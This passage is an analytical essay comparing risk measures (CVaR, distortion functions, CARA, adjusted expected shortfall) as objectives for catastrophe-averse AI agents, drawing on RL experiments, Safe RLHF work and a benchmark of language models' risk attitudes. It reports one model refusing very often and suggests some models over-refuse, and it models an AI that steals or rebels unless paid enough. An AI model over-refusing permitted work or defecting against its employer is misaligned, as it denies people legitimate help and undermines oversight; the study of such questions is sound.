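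- In a landing game, touching down on the right adds a random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100. Only their agents came close to always landing on the left, and they had the best tail results.
- In a balancing task, moving too far to one side adds random noise to the reward at every step. Standard CVaR training avoided the noisy side but learned slowly, and two newer methods learned quickly but did not reliably avoid it. Luo and Delage's agents managed both.

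The agents encountered danger less often here because they stayed away from it. But in the landing and balancing tasks the noise averages zero, so avoiding it does not lower the average payoff. An agent with even the slightest aversion to spread would therefore favour the safe side. These tasks test whether an algorithm can find cautious behaviour, but they reveal little about how much payoff an agent would give up for safety.

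### How rare the dangers were

The rarest danger in these experiments, the surge in requests, occurs in about one attempt in 72. The guard is present in one attempt in five. The running robot has a 10% chance of a 70-point penalty at each step when it goes too fast. These dangers are all far more common than the one-in-a-million risks for which the choice of objective matters most.

Ordinary training could not have taught the agents much about rarer accidents. The driving agents made 200,000 training drives, so an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per drive had about an 18% chance of happening even once. If it never happens, the algorithm learns nothing about it, whatever the distortion function. Oversampling can fill this gap for dangers that designers know how to simulate, but not every danger is as easy to think of as hard braking.

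The simulated disasters also did not carry over between attempts. The simulator reset a crashed car for the next drive, so the agent could learn from many crashes. An agent in the real world might not get a second attempt after a catastrophe, and its designer could not then use the catastrophe to improve it.

### Constraining the whole distribution of harm

Developers of language models face a similar problem, since a chatbot that is harmless on average may occasionally produce something dangerous. In 2024, Chaudhary and colleagues fine-tuned language models on CVaR to reduce toxic output. A more recent approach compares whole distributions of harm.

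*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) builds on a method called Safe RLHF. In Safe RLHF, human raters compare pairs of answers for helpfulness and, separately, for harmfulness. Developers fit a reward model to the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model to the harmfulness comparisons, then train the chatbot to earn a high reward while keeping its average cost below a limit. The paper replaces this limit with a quantile-by-quantile comparison between the costs of the chatbot's answers and those of an earlier reference version. If the new version's cost is no higher at any quantile, a relation called first-order stochastic dominance, then the new version is at least as good on every spectral risk measure.

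The constraint that Chittepu and colleagues train on is weaker than dominance. It requires the weighted improvements across quantiles to total at least 10, but does not subtract the reverse gaps, where costs got worse. Suppose the weights are those of CVaR at α = 0.05, so each case in the worst 5% counts 20 times. If costs fall by 13 in four of those five percentage points, the total is 20 × 0.04 × 13 = 10.4, which satisfies the constraint. It would still be satisfied if costs in the worst 1% rose by 1,000, although the average over the worst 5% would then be about 190 higher. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on the reverse gaps vanishing, and say that these typically approach zero as training converges.

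They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with several sets of weights and compared it with Safe RLHF. The table gives the share of answers that the cost model classed as safe. The last column gives results on HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Another language model judged which model's answer was less harmful, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

| Constraint | Safe answers | HarmBench: beat / lost to Safe RLHF |
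|---|---|---|
| None (the reference version) | 55% | 12% / 68% |
| Average cost (Safe RLHF) | 93% | – |
| Equal weights | 92% | 38% / 40% |
| VaR weights | 88% | 40% / 32% |
| CVaR weights | 97% | 29% / 25% |
| Exponential weights, falling smoothly from the worst case | 96% | 28% / 20% |

With CVaR weights, the share of unsafe answers fell from 7% to 3%. The tail of the cost distribution also improved, but the average cost was higher than under Safe RLHF, and the model more often lost to Safe RLHF on helpfulness. Exponential weights gave nearly the same safety without that loss of helpfulness. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit because the cost model that graded the answers also supplied the training signal. On HarmBench, with an independent judge, the advantage of CVaR weights was smaller than the variation between training runs, and the advantage of exponential weights was slightly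 clearer.

The cost scale is a deeper difficulty for using this against catastrophes. Under the standard formula for fitting such models, the probability that raters judge one answer more harmful than another is 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the difference in their costs. If raters judge an insult worse than a polite reply 999 times in 1,000, the costs differ by about 6.9. If they judge a recipe for a nerve agent worse than an insult 999 times in 1,000, the difference is the same. The scale measures how reliably people agree about which answer is worse, so the worst answers imaginable may score only a few points above rude ones. A distortion objective takes the costs as given, so it cannot correct this.

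### Attitudes to risk in deployed models

Developers of commercial language models do not generally train them to have an explicit attitude to risk, but the models behave as if they had one. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, a Rethink Priorities study, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measured this attitude in nine models. They offered each model a choice between a 50-50 gamble and a sure amount, varied the sure amount, and recorded the amount at which the model switched.

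Newer models were closer to risk-neutral. In one test, models chose between a gamble that paid 20 tokens or nothing and a range of sure amounts in whole tokens. A model that maximises expected value switches from the gamble to the sure amount between 9 and 10, which is recorded as about 9.5. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models calculate the expected value and choose accordingly. Older models were also closer to neutral when the format made the calculation easier, for instance when the prompt asked them to reason before answering.

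Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 are the exceptions. Opus 5 was clearly more cautious than the other leading models, and Opus 5.5 was even more cautious and very often refused. The study raises the possibility that leading models are splitting into persistently risk-neutral ones and ones so cautious that they refuse too much.

Opus 5 was also less consistent. The study measures stability by the standard deviation of the switching point over repeated runs, which was 0.312 tokens for Opus 5 and 0.034 or less for three other leading models. (The study's text calls Opus 5 more stable, but a higher standard deviation means less stability.) Showing Opus 5 all the sure amounts together instead of one at a time moved its switching point by about 1.5 tokens.

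### From small stakes to large ones

The most relevant test for distortion objectives used gambles with expected values from $10 to $10 million, each paying either 0.5 or 1.5 times its expected value. The risk premium is the share of the expected value that the model would give up to avoid the gamble. A distortion agent values the gamble at (1.5 − g(½)) times its expected value, so its premium is g(½) − 0.5 at every scale. The last two columns of the table give the value of g(½) that would explain each model's choices.

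| Model | Premium at $10 | Premium at $10 million | g(½) at $10 | g(½) at $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0% | 8% | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% | 0.60 | 0.74 |

No single distortion function fits any of these rows exactly, though one close to the plain mean would describe Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, two smaller models that stayed within 4% of neutral throughout. For the other four, the designer of a distortion agent would have to choose whether to match their behavior at small stakes or at large ones, because the agent's percentage premium would not change with the stakes. With the square-root distortion, it would demand about 21% whether the gamble was worth 10 dollars or 10 million.

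Constant absolute risk aversion doesn't fit either. If its parameter were set to give a premium of 15% at 10 million dollars, the premium would be about 1.6% at a million and almost zero at 10 dollars, but Opus 5 and Gemini gave up 5% at 10 dollars. To match them, a rule would need both a distortion and a utility curve, or a utility curve of another shape. Mikaelson and colleagues did not try to separate a model's dislike of risk from the declining value of extra money, and they are unsure why the larger models respond to stakes. The models may be copying people, who also become more cautious as stakes rise, or training them to behave responsibly may have made them do so.

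These results warn against judging an agent by small trials. A manager who tested Sonnet 5 with small sums would see it give up 10% for safety, then find it giving up 24% with the whole fund. In this case the agent became more cautious, but the manager could not have predicted the direction of the change from the small trials. Training has the same problem. If a developer trains a model to demand a 5% premium on gambles worth between 10 and 1,000 dollars, a distortion agent with g(½) = 0.55 fits that training perfectly and accepts the same odds when the gamble is worth a billion. An agent whose caution grows with stakes could fit the training almost as well and behave quite differently at a billion, so the developer cannot tell from the training examples which agent they have produced.

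Caution also grew slowly. Opus 5's premium rose by about ten percentage points while the stakes rose a millionfold. That increase, in a test where no gamble could lose money, is far from an outright refusal of a catastrophic gamble.

### Caution that does not come from probabilities

Some of the most cautious choices had little to do with how a model weighs chances. In one scenario, Opus 5 could choose a rule that let it make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or an even gamble between 80 and 10, which averages 45. It chose 14. A distortion agent that wanted independence would do so only if g(½) were above 0.94. But Opus 5 said that it did not value independence for its own sake and that oversight catches its mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini treated independence as a quantity to maximise and took the gamble when offered 34 for certain. Mikaelson and colleagues caution that Opus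 5's explanation may not be accurate. If it is, the models disagreed about what counts as a good outcome.

In other scenarios, a bad result triggered a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank. Some models then avoided the bad result almost regardless of the gain, and rewording the scenario hardly changed their choices. When no consequence was stated, rewording shifted their choices several times as much. This behaviour resembles a fixed limit on risk more than a smooth reweighting of probabilities, and it seems to depend on the prompt naming the disaster.

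When the tokens had no stated use, five of the nine models chose differently depending on who stood to gain or lose. Kimi K3 switched at 9.60 tokens when choosing for itself and 7.76 when choosing for a person. Opus 5 switched at 9.10 for itself, 7.98 for a person and 9.48 for another AI. This roughly fits the view that an agent should be more careful with other people's interests, but Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 made no such distinction.

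Every gamble in the study had even odds, as Mikaelson and colleagues point out, so the study measures a model's attitude to risk at only one probability and leaves its treatment of rare disasters almost entirely open. Suppose a model's choices imply g(½) = 0.65, as Opus 5's did at 10 million dollars. If its distortion function were that of CVaR, α would be about 0.77 and a one-in-a-million loss would get 1.3 times its ordinary weight. If the function were a power, the exponent would be about 0.62 and the same loss would get 187 times its ordinary weight. An agent with either function would make the same choices in every 50-50 gamble of that size.

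## Alternatives compared on the same tests

An agent with a distortion objective can pass at most three of the five tests, whichever distortion function g it uses. It fails the stakes test because the objective is linear in outcomes, and it can't pass both the limited compensation and responsiveness tests. It refuses every prize at some probability of catastrophe only if g reaches 1 at that probability. But g is then flat at all higher probabilities, so the agent doesn't respond to changes in the risk above that point.

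The alternatives below can do better than distortion risk measures because each has a parameter with a unit. As before, a catastrophe is a loss of 1,000,000 and an ordinary task is worth 10.

### Constant absolute risk aversion

An agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), u(w) = 1 − exp(−aw), accepts a gamble X when the average of exp(−aX) is below 1. If a is 5 per million, a loss of 1,000,000 counts as exp(5), or about 148, in that average.

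This agent passes all five tests. It treats a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe as equivalent to a certain loss of about 2,900, so it prefers the certain loss of 100 (spread). It accepts a 1% chance of losing 100 if it otherwise gains 5, but refuses the same odds with a million at stake, because 1% of 148 is more than 1 (stakes). An even chance of catastrophe adds 74 to the average, which no prize can offset (limited compensation). Cutting the chance from 10% to 9% always lowers the average (responsiveness). A one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe lowers the value of an ordinary task from 10 to about 9.97 (usefulness).

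The result depends on how well *a* matches the size of the catastrophe. If *a* is below about 2.6 per million, the agent accepts the 1% gamble with a million at stake. If *a* is above about 11.7 per million, it refuses the ordinary task. With *a* at 5 per million, it passes every test only for catastrophes between about 510,000 and 2.2 million. It will do an ordinary task that risks losing 10 million only if the chance of that loss is below about one in 10²⁶.

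Forethought lists four advantages of CARA over other kinds of risk aversion, including rank-dependent utility. One is that CARA utility has an upper limit, so no takeover prize is large enough to outweigh a sufficiently reliable wage. At Forethought's example setting, a = 0.01 per dollar, the agent prefers 500 dollars for certain to a 99% chance of any sum, however large. The CVaR agent at α = 0.05 would instead take a 99% chance of any sum over 625 dollars, and the square-root agent would take a 99% chance of any sum over 556. Rank-dependent utility has the same advantage only if its utility function has an upper limit.

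Another advantage of a CARA agent is that it does not become bolder as it gets richer. Distortion agents share this property, because adding a sure amount to every option never changes how they rank the options. But they lack the additive consistency described earlier, the stronger property from which Forethought derives this one.

That stronger property also makes CARA easier to train. A trainer who wants to reward the right choice between two gambles does not need to know what else the agent owns, expects to earn or counts as its own. Forethought proposes a method called Payment-Augmented Reinforcement Learning, which pays the agent during ordinary training. The payments are sized so that each unit of reward raises the agent's utility by the same amount. If that amount is 0.1, with a = 0.01 and no discounting, the agent receives $10.54 for the first unit of reward, $11.78 for the second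 and $69.31 for the ninth. An algorithm that maximises average reward then also maximises expected utility of money. The designer has to cap the total reward, because a tenth unit would require an infinite payment. The agent learns nothing about risk from tasks with only two possible total rewards, because the best policy there is to maximise the chance of the higher one.

No payment rule of this kind can train a distortion agent, because the agent's score is not the average of any fixed function of the payoff. It is less certain whether CARA training works at high stakes. Forethought reports initial experiments in which language models that learned caution at low stakes kept much but not all of that caution at astronomically high stakes.

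CARA's remaining advantage is stability under reflection. A CARA agent satisfies the axioms of expected utility, so the usual money pumps do not work on it, and it has no reason to become risk-neutral when it faces many independent gambles. Forethought concedes that the agent's choice in the takeover example can look unwise.

The drawback is the pessimism about remote risks described earlier. With a = 0.01, no gain can make up for a chance above 1 in 485 million of losing 2,000 units, and this limit falls by a factor of ten for each further 230 units of possible loss.

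Raising a also creates a new kind of misbehaviour. When the agent can choose between a 51% chance of 394 dollars for cooperating and a 99% chance of stealing 10 dollars, it cooperates at a = 0.01 but steals once a exceeds about 0.07. Lowering a to one in a million makes the agent almost neutral about gambles of around 1,000 dollars, but the payment needed to keep it from rebelling rises to 3.94 million dollars.

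Forethought's proposal concerns resources the AI can spend as it likes, such as money or computing time. An AI that is cautious about these can still be reckless with the safety of a city. Forethought considers it useful that an employer could pay such an AI to be risk-neutral about the employer's money, much as hedge funds pay traders who are cautious about their own. Fining the AI for causing harm would help only up to a point. If it has 394 dollars to lose, it can be fined no more than that, whether an accident kills ten people or ten million. The results for the five tests therefore apply only if the payoff measures harm to the world.

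### What dropping positive homogeneity restores

The entropic risk measure ranks gambles in the same order as the CARA rule, so it gets the same results on the tests. Its advantage over a distortion measure is easiest to see by imagining an adversary who changes the probabilities. Castagnoli and colleagues give the general form, which for payoffs is

V(X) = min over P of { E_P[X] + R(P|Q)/a }.

Here Q is the agent's own distribution, P is the adversary's, and their relative entropy, R(P|Q), measures how far P departs from Q. Under CVaR at α = 0.05, the adversary can multiply any probability by up to 20 without penalty, but by no more than that. The entropic measure sets no limit but applies a penalty that grows with R(P|Q), so the adversary multiplies the probabilities of larger losses by larger factors. With a at 5 per million, the worst-case distribution multiplies a one-in-a-million chance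 of losing 100,000 by 1.6, of losing a million by 148, and of losing two million by more than 21,000.

Giving up positive homogeneity is necessary for this but not sufficient. Herdegen and colleagues provide a test for any translation-invariant measure whose risk grows at least in proportion to scale. As gambles are scaled up, the agent eventually refuses every one with some chance of loss if and only if the risk divided by the scale approaches the worst possible loss of the original gamble. The entropic measure passes this test. A convex measure that adds a fixed surcharge to CVaR for large positions would fail, because the surcharge becomes negligible relative to the position as the position grows.

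For convex measures that meet a mild continuity condition, they show that the property fails exactly when there is a gamble with a possible loss that the agent could add to any position without increasing its measured risk. Selling disaster insurance under a CVaR limit was such a gamble. The entropic measure allows no such gamble. Under the conditions of the theorem on sequences of decisions, the entropic family is also the only one that stays time consistent while depending only on the distribution of the total payoff.

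### Different limits at different depths

In *Adjusted Expected Shortfall*, Burzoni, Munari and Wang (2020) apply CVaR at many levels at once because an average can hide the worst outcomes it includes. They compare two normally distributed payoffs, one with mean −1 and standard deviation 0.125, the other with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Both have a CVaR of about −1.33 at the 1% level, although the second can turn out far worse.

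In their measure, each level α has an allowance r(α) for the average loss in the worst fraction α of cases, and deeper levels have larger allowances. In terms of payoffs, the score is

V(X) = min over α of { CVaR_α(X) + r(α) },

which is below 0 whenever the average loss at any level exceeds its allowance. If the allowance is 0 at the 1% level and 0.1 at the 0.25% level, the two payoffs score −1.33 and −1.45. Ordinary CVaR is the case with no allowance at one level and an unlimited allowance at every deeper one.

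Burzoni and colleagues also applied a two-level version to daily returns on the S&P 500 and Nasdaq from 1999 to mid-2020. It roughly matched ordinary CVaR most of the time but was visibly higher in the crises of 2000, 2008 and 2020. They suggest a regulator could set separate limits for one-in-100, one-in-1,000 and one-in-100,000 events.

Suppose a designer allows an agent no loss on average overall, an average loss of up to 10,000 in the worst 1% of cases, and up to 100,000 in the worst 0.01%. The agent accepts the 1% gamble at small stakes, where only the overall average matters, but refuses it with a million at stake, because it would then lose a million in the worst 1% of cases. It refuses an even chance of catastrophe whatever the prize, and it does ordinary work. But it fails the responsiveness test, as CVaR does. The stakes problem also returns for rarer losses, since the agent accepts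 a gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of loss at every scale if the gain is more than about 1% of the loss.

Adding more levels fixes both faults. The designer can extend the pattern of the three allowances to every depth below the overall average by setting r(α) = 1,000/√α. A loss of L with probability p then breaks a limit when √p × L exceeds 1,000, which has the same form as the old Dutch criterion for industrial sites. For a catastrophe of 1,000,000, the limit is a probability of one in a million. No prize can make the agent accept a higher probability, but it still does an ordinary task worth 10 when the probability is just below the limit. A rule that weighs capped gains against losses would need a much wider gap between the probability above which it refuses every prize and the probability below which it accepts ordinary tasks.

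This version passes all five tests, but passes responsiveness only narrowly. An agent using it would pay about 170 to cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9%, while a risk-neutral agent would pay 10,000. The measure also changes steeply at the critical probability, so small estimation errors matter there, and the spread of losses does not affect it until a loss exceeds some limit. *Adjusted Expected Shortfall* leaves the user to choose the allowances, and so to decide how large a loss is tolerable at every depth. *Risk measures based on target risk profiles* (2024) replaces the CVaRs in this construction with other families of measures and identifies conditions under which the result is positively homogeneous. A designer who wants the measure to pass the stakes test should avoid those conditions.

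### Utility with a ceiling and a floor

An agent could also maximise expected utility with limits on both gains and losses. It could cap gains at 1,000 and square losses, as before, but count every loss above 10 million as 10 million. This rule passed all five tests without the limit on losses, and adding the limit does not change the results because the test catastrophe is a loss well below 10 million.

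Because of the floor, no risk below about one in 10 billion can stop the agent from working, however large the possible loss. Without the floor, a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing 8 billion would count as a loss of about 64,000, and the agent would refuse the ordinary task.

But the agent is then indifferent among the largest catastrophes. It would give up nothing to reduce a loss of 8 billion to one of 10 million. If it faced a certain loss of 10 million, it would prefer a 99.9% chance of losing 8 billion and a 0.1% chance of losing nothing. The catastrophe-averse agent would therefore seek risk in the situations where caution matters most.

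Lowering the floor to the worst physically possible outcome removes the indifference but makes the agent sensitive to remote risks again. If the floor is a loss of 8 billion, the agent refuses the ordinary task whenever the chance of that loss exceeds about 1.6 in 10¹⁶. No estimate of a real danger could be precise enough to show that a task's risk is below that threshold.

### A separate weight for rare catastrophes

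Chichilnisky (2000), in *An axiomatic approach to choice under uncertainty with catastrophic risks*, argues that expected utility neglects rare disasters. She mentions a calculation that the United States would lose at most 2.5% of its gross domestic product if all its irrigation water and farm produce disappeared. The fault in that calculation lies in measuring harm by market prices, and treating probabilities differently would not correct it.

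Chichilnisky's formal argument is a lemma. Suppose the absolute value of utility never exceeds K, and one option beats another by δ in expected utility. Changing what happens in events with a total probability below δ/(6K) moves each option's expected utility by less than δ/3, so the ranking stays the same. With K = 1,000,000 and δ = 10, changes to events with a total probability below 1 in 600,000 cannot reverse the choice. She calls a rule with this property insensitive to small-probability events.

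This insensitivity is weak because the threshold depends on δ. When two options differ only in risk, δ depends only on that difference, and an expected-utility agent will choose the safer option however rare the catastrophe. When payoffs are bounded, CVaR and the square-root distortion are insensitive in the same weak sense.

Chichilnisky's axioms require sensitivity both to rare events and to common ones, together with linearity and continuity in utility. She proves that any rule satisfying them has the form

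W(X) = θE[u(X)] + (1−θ)φ(u(X)),

with θ strictly between 0 and 1. The term φ is a purely finitely additive measure, which gives no weight to any bounded set of states. In her example, the states are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and φ is the limit of utility as the numbers increase. A catastrophe confined to state 7, or to the first billion states, has no effect on this limit. For an agent whose model contains finitely many states, the rule reduces to expected utility. The extra term therefore does nothing in any of the five gambles, although they are the kind of choice for which she wanted it.

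In her practical example, by contrast, an electricity company would maximise the expected amount of power it supplies while minimising the probability of reaching a critical level that triggers a blackout. One way to apply this to an agent is to take the expected payoff and subtract a penalty of c times the probability of losing 500,000 or more. With c at 10 million, the agent avoids spread, refuses the 1% gamble with a million at stake, responds to any cut in risk and does ordinary work. It fails the limited compensation test, since a prize above 11 million makes it accept a 50% chance of catastrophe.

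This rule is expected utility with a fixed extra penalty for crossing a threshold, so it violates Chichilnisky's axiom of sensitivity to rare events, although she says otherwise. The fixed penalty also stops working at very large scales. The agent refuses a gamble with a 1% chance of losing L and a 99% chance of gaining L/20 when L is between 500,000 and about 2.5 million, then accepts it again for every larger L. Herdegen and colleagues call such reversals disturbing. Measures whose risk grows at least in proportion to scale cannot produce them, because under these measures shrinking an acceptable gamble never makes it unacceptable.

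### A cap on the probability of catastrophe

The ceiling agent from the first comparison, whose limit was 1 in 1,000, failed the responsiveness test because it rejected both risky plans. In practice some danger may exist whatever the agent does, so the designer must specify what it should do when every option exceeds the limit.

If the agent then chooses the option with the lowest chance of catastrophe, it passes the responsiveness test. But it would also shut down the power grid in the earlier example, and would give up almost anything to cut the risk by a further hundredth of a percent. If it instead reverts to maximising expected payoff, it avoids that extreme, but it will accept a higher risk for a large enough prize whenever the existing risk is above the cap. Neither fallback makes the agent averse to spread, because below the cap it still considers only expected payoff.

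A cap is more useful when combined with an objective that already responds to scale. Suppose a designer sets a CARA agent's coefficient a to a thousandth of what it should be. The agent would be almost risk-neutral about a loss of a million, but a cap would still stop it from taking a 1% chance of catastrophe for a large prize. Both safeguards rely on the same probability estimates, so an agent that overlooks a danger will misjudge it under both.

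### Tiny probabilities and enormous values

Every rule so far has to decide how to treat extremely unlikely outcomes of extreme size, and *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) proves that every way of doing so has implausible consequences. It imagines someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working.

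There are only three ways to respond to this series of trades. A reckless rule accepts them all, so however good the sure thing and however small the chance, some prize is large enough to justify the gamble. A timid rule rejects at least one trade, so at some point a slight fall in probability outweighs any increase in the prize. The third response is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The rules considered here each put all options in a single ranking, so they can only be reckless or timid.

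Distorting probabilities does not by itself prevent recklessness. Beckstead and Thomas show this for Buchak's theory, where a prize y with probability p has value r(p)u(y). Since r(p) is positive, this value grows without limit as the prize grows, unless u is bounded. A distortion agent values outcomes linearly, so its u is unbounded. A square-root agent gives a tiny chance p of a gain a weight of about p/2. It would therefore give up a sure million for a one-in-a-trillion chance of slightly more than 2 × 10¹⁸, while a risk-neutral agent would require a prize about half as large.

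CVaR avoids recklessness about gains only by giving most of them no weight. At α = 0.05, the agent prefers a 96% chance of gaining 1 to a 95% chance of gaining any amount. CARA is also timid, but because its utility levels off. Beckstead and Thomas give an example in which the gains are lives. A mechanism has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. One improvement makes it save 10,000 instead, except that in 1% of the cases where it works it saves 999. A second improvement raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. Each change looks plainly worthwhile, but a CARA agent with a = 0.01 per life saved accepts the first and rejects the second, because it values the extra 90,000 lives at almost nothing.

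Timid rules can also make the value of an action depend on distant events that it cannot affect. Suppose there is a chance p that 2,000 people in another galaxy will be saved, whatever the agent does. The same CARA agent would rather save 2,000 people in a separate event 100 million times less likely than save any number of other people only if the distant people survive. CARA agents ignore independent background risk, but that does not help here because the payoff of the second option depends on whether the distant people survive.

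The same three-way choice applies to losses. An agent that is reckless about losses would accept any certain loss to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently larger one, so it fails the usefulness test if the remote catastrophe is large enough. An agent that is timid about losses treats a slight increase in the probability of a loss as worse than any increase in its size. The capped agent does this at its threshold, where it prefers a 0.09% chance of losing a billion to a 0.11% chance of losing a million. Beckstead and Thomas think their arguments are especially strong against timidity about losses, since additional years of suffering do not seem to become less bad as they add up.

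Every concave distortion is reckless about losses, because g(p) is positive for any positive p, but the size of loss at which this matters varies enormously. Suppose an agent can accept either a one-in-a-trillion chance of a large loss or a certain loss of 1,000,000. Under CVaR at α = 0.05, the agent prefers the certain loss only if the possible loss exceeds 5 × 10¹⁶. Under the square-root distortion, the threshold is a trillion. If losses are deaths, neither threshold can be reached, because only about eight billion people are alive. The threshold is about a billion for adjusted CVaR with allowances at every depth, and only about 6.5 million for the CARA agent with a = 5 per million. CVaR's linearity in outcomes therefore keeps remote dangers from dominating its choices.

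The table uses the settings given above. "Penalty" is the rule based on Chichilnisky's electricity example, with linear payoffs, and "partly" means that the rule starts accepting again at larger stakes. When every option breaks the cap, the capped agent chooses the one with the lowest chance of catastrophe. The last two columns show how each rule treats tiny chances of enormous gains and losses.

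| Rule | Spread | Stakes | Limited compensation | Responsiveness | Usefulness | Vast gains | Vast losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, α=0.05 | yes | no | yes | no | yes | timid | reckless |
| Square-root distortion | yes | no | no | yes | no | reckless | reckless |
| Wang distortion, η=1 | yes | no | no | yes | yes | reckless | reckless |
| Worst case | yes | no | yes | no | no | timid | reckless |
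| CARA or entropic, a=5 per million | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | timid | reckless |
| Adjusted CVaR, three levels | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | timid | reckless |
| Adjusted CVaR, every level | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | timid | reckless |
| Utility with ceiling and floor | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | timid | timid |
| Penalty | yes | partly | no | yes | yes | reckless | reckless |
| Cap of 1 in 1,000 | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | reckless | timid |
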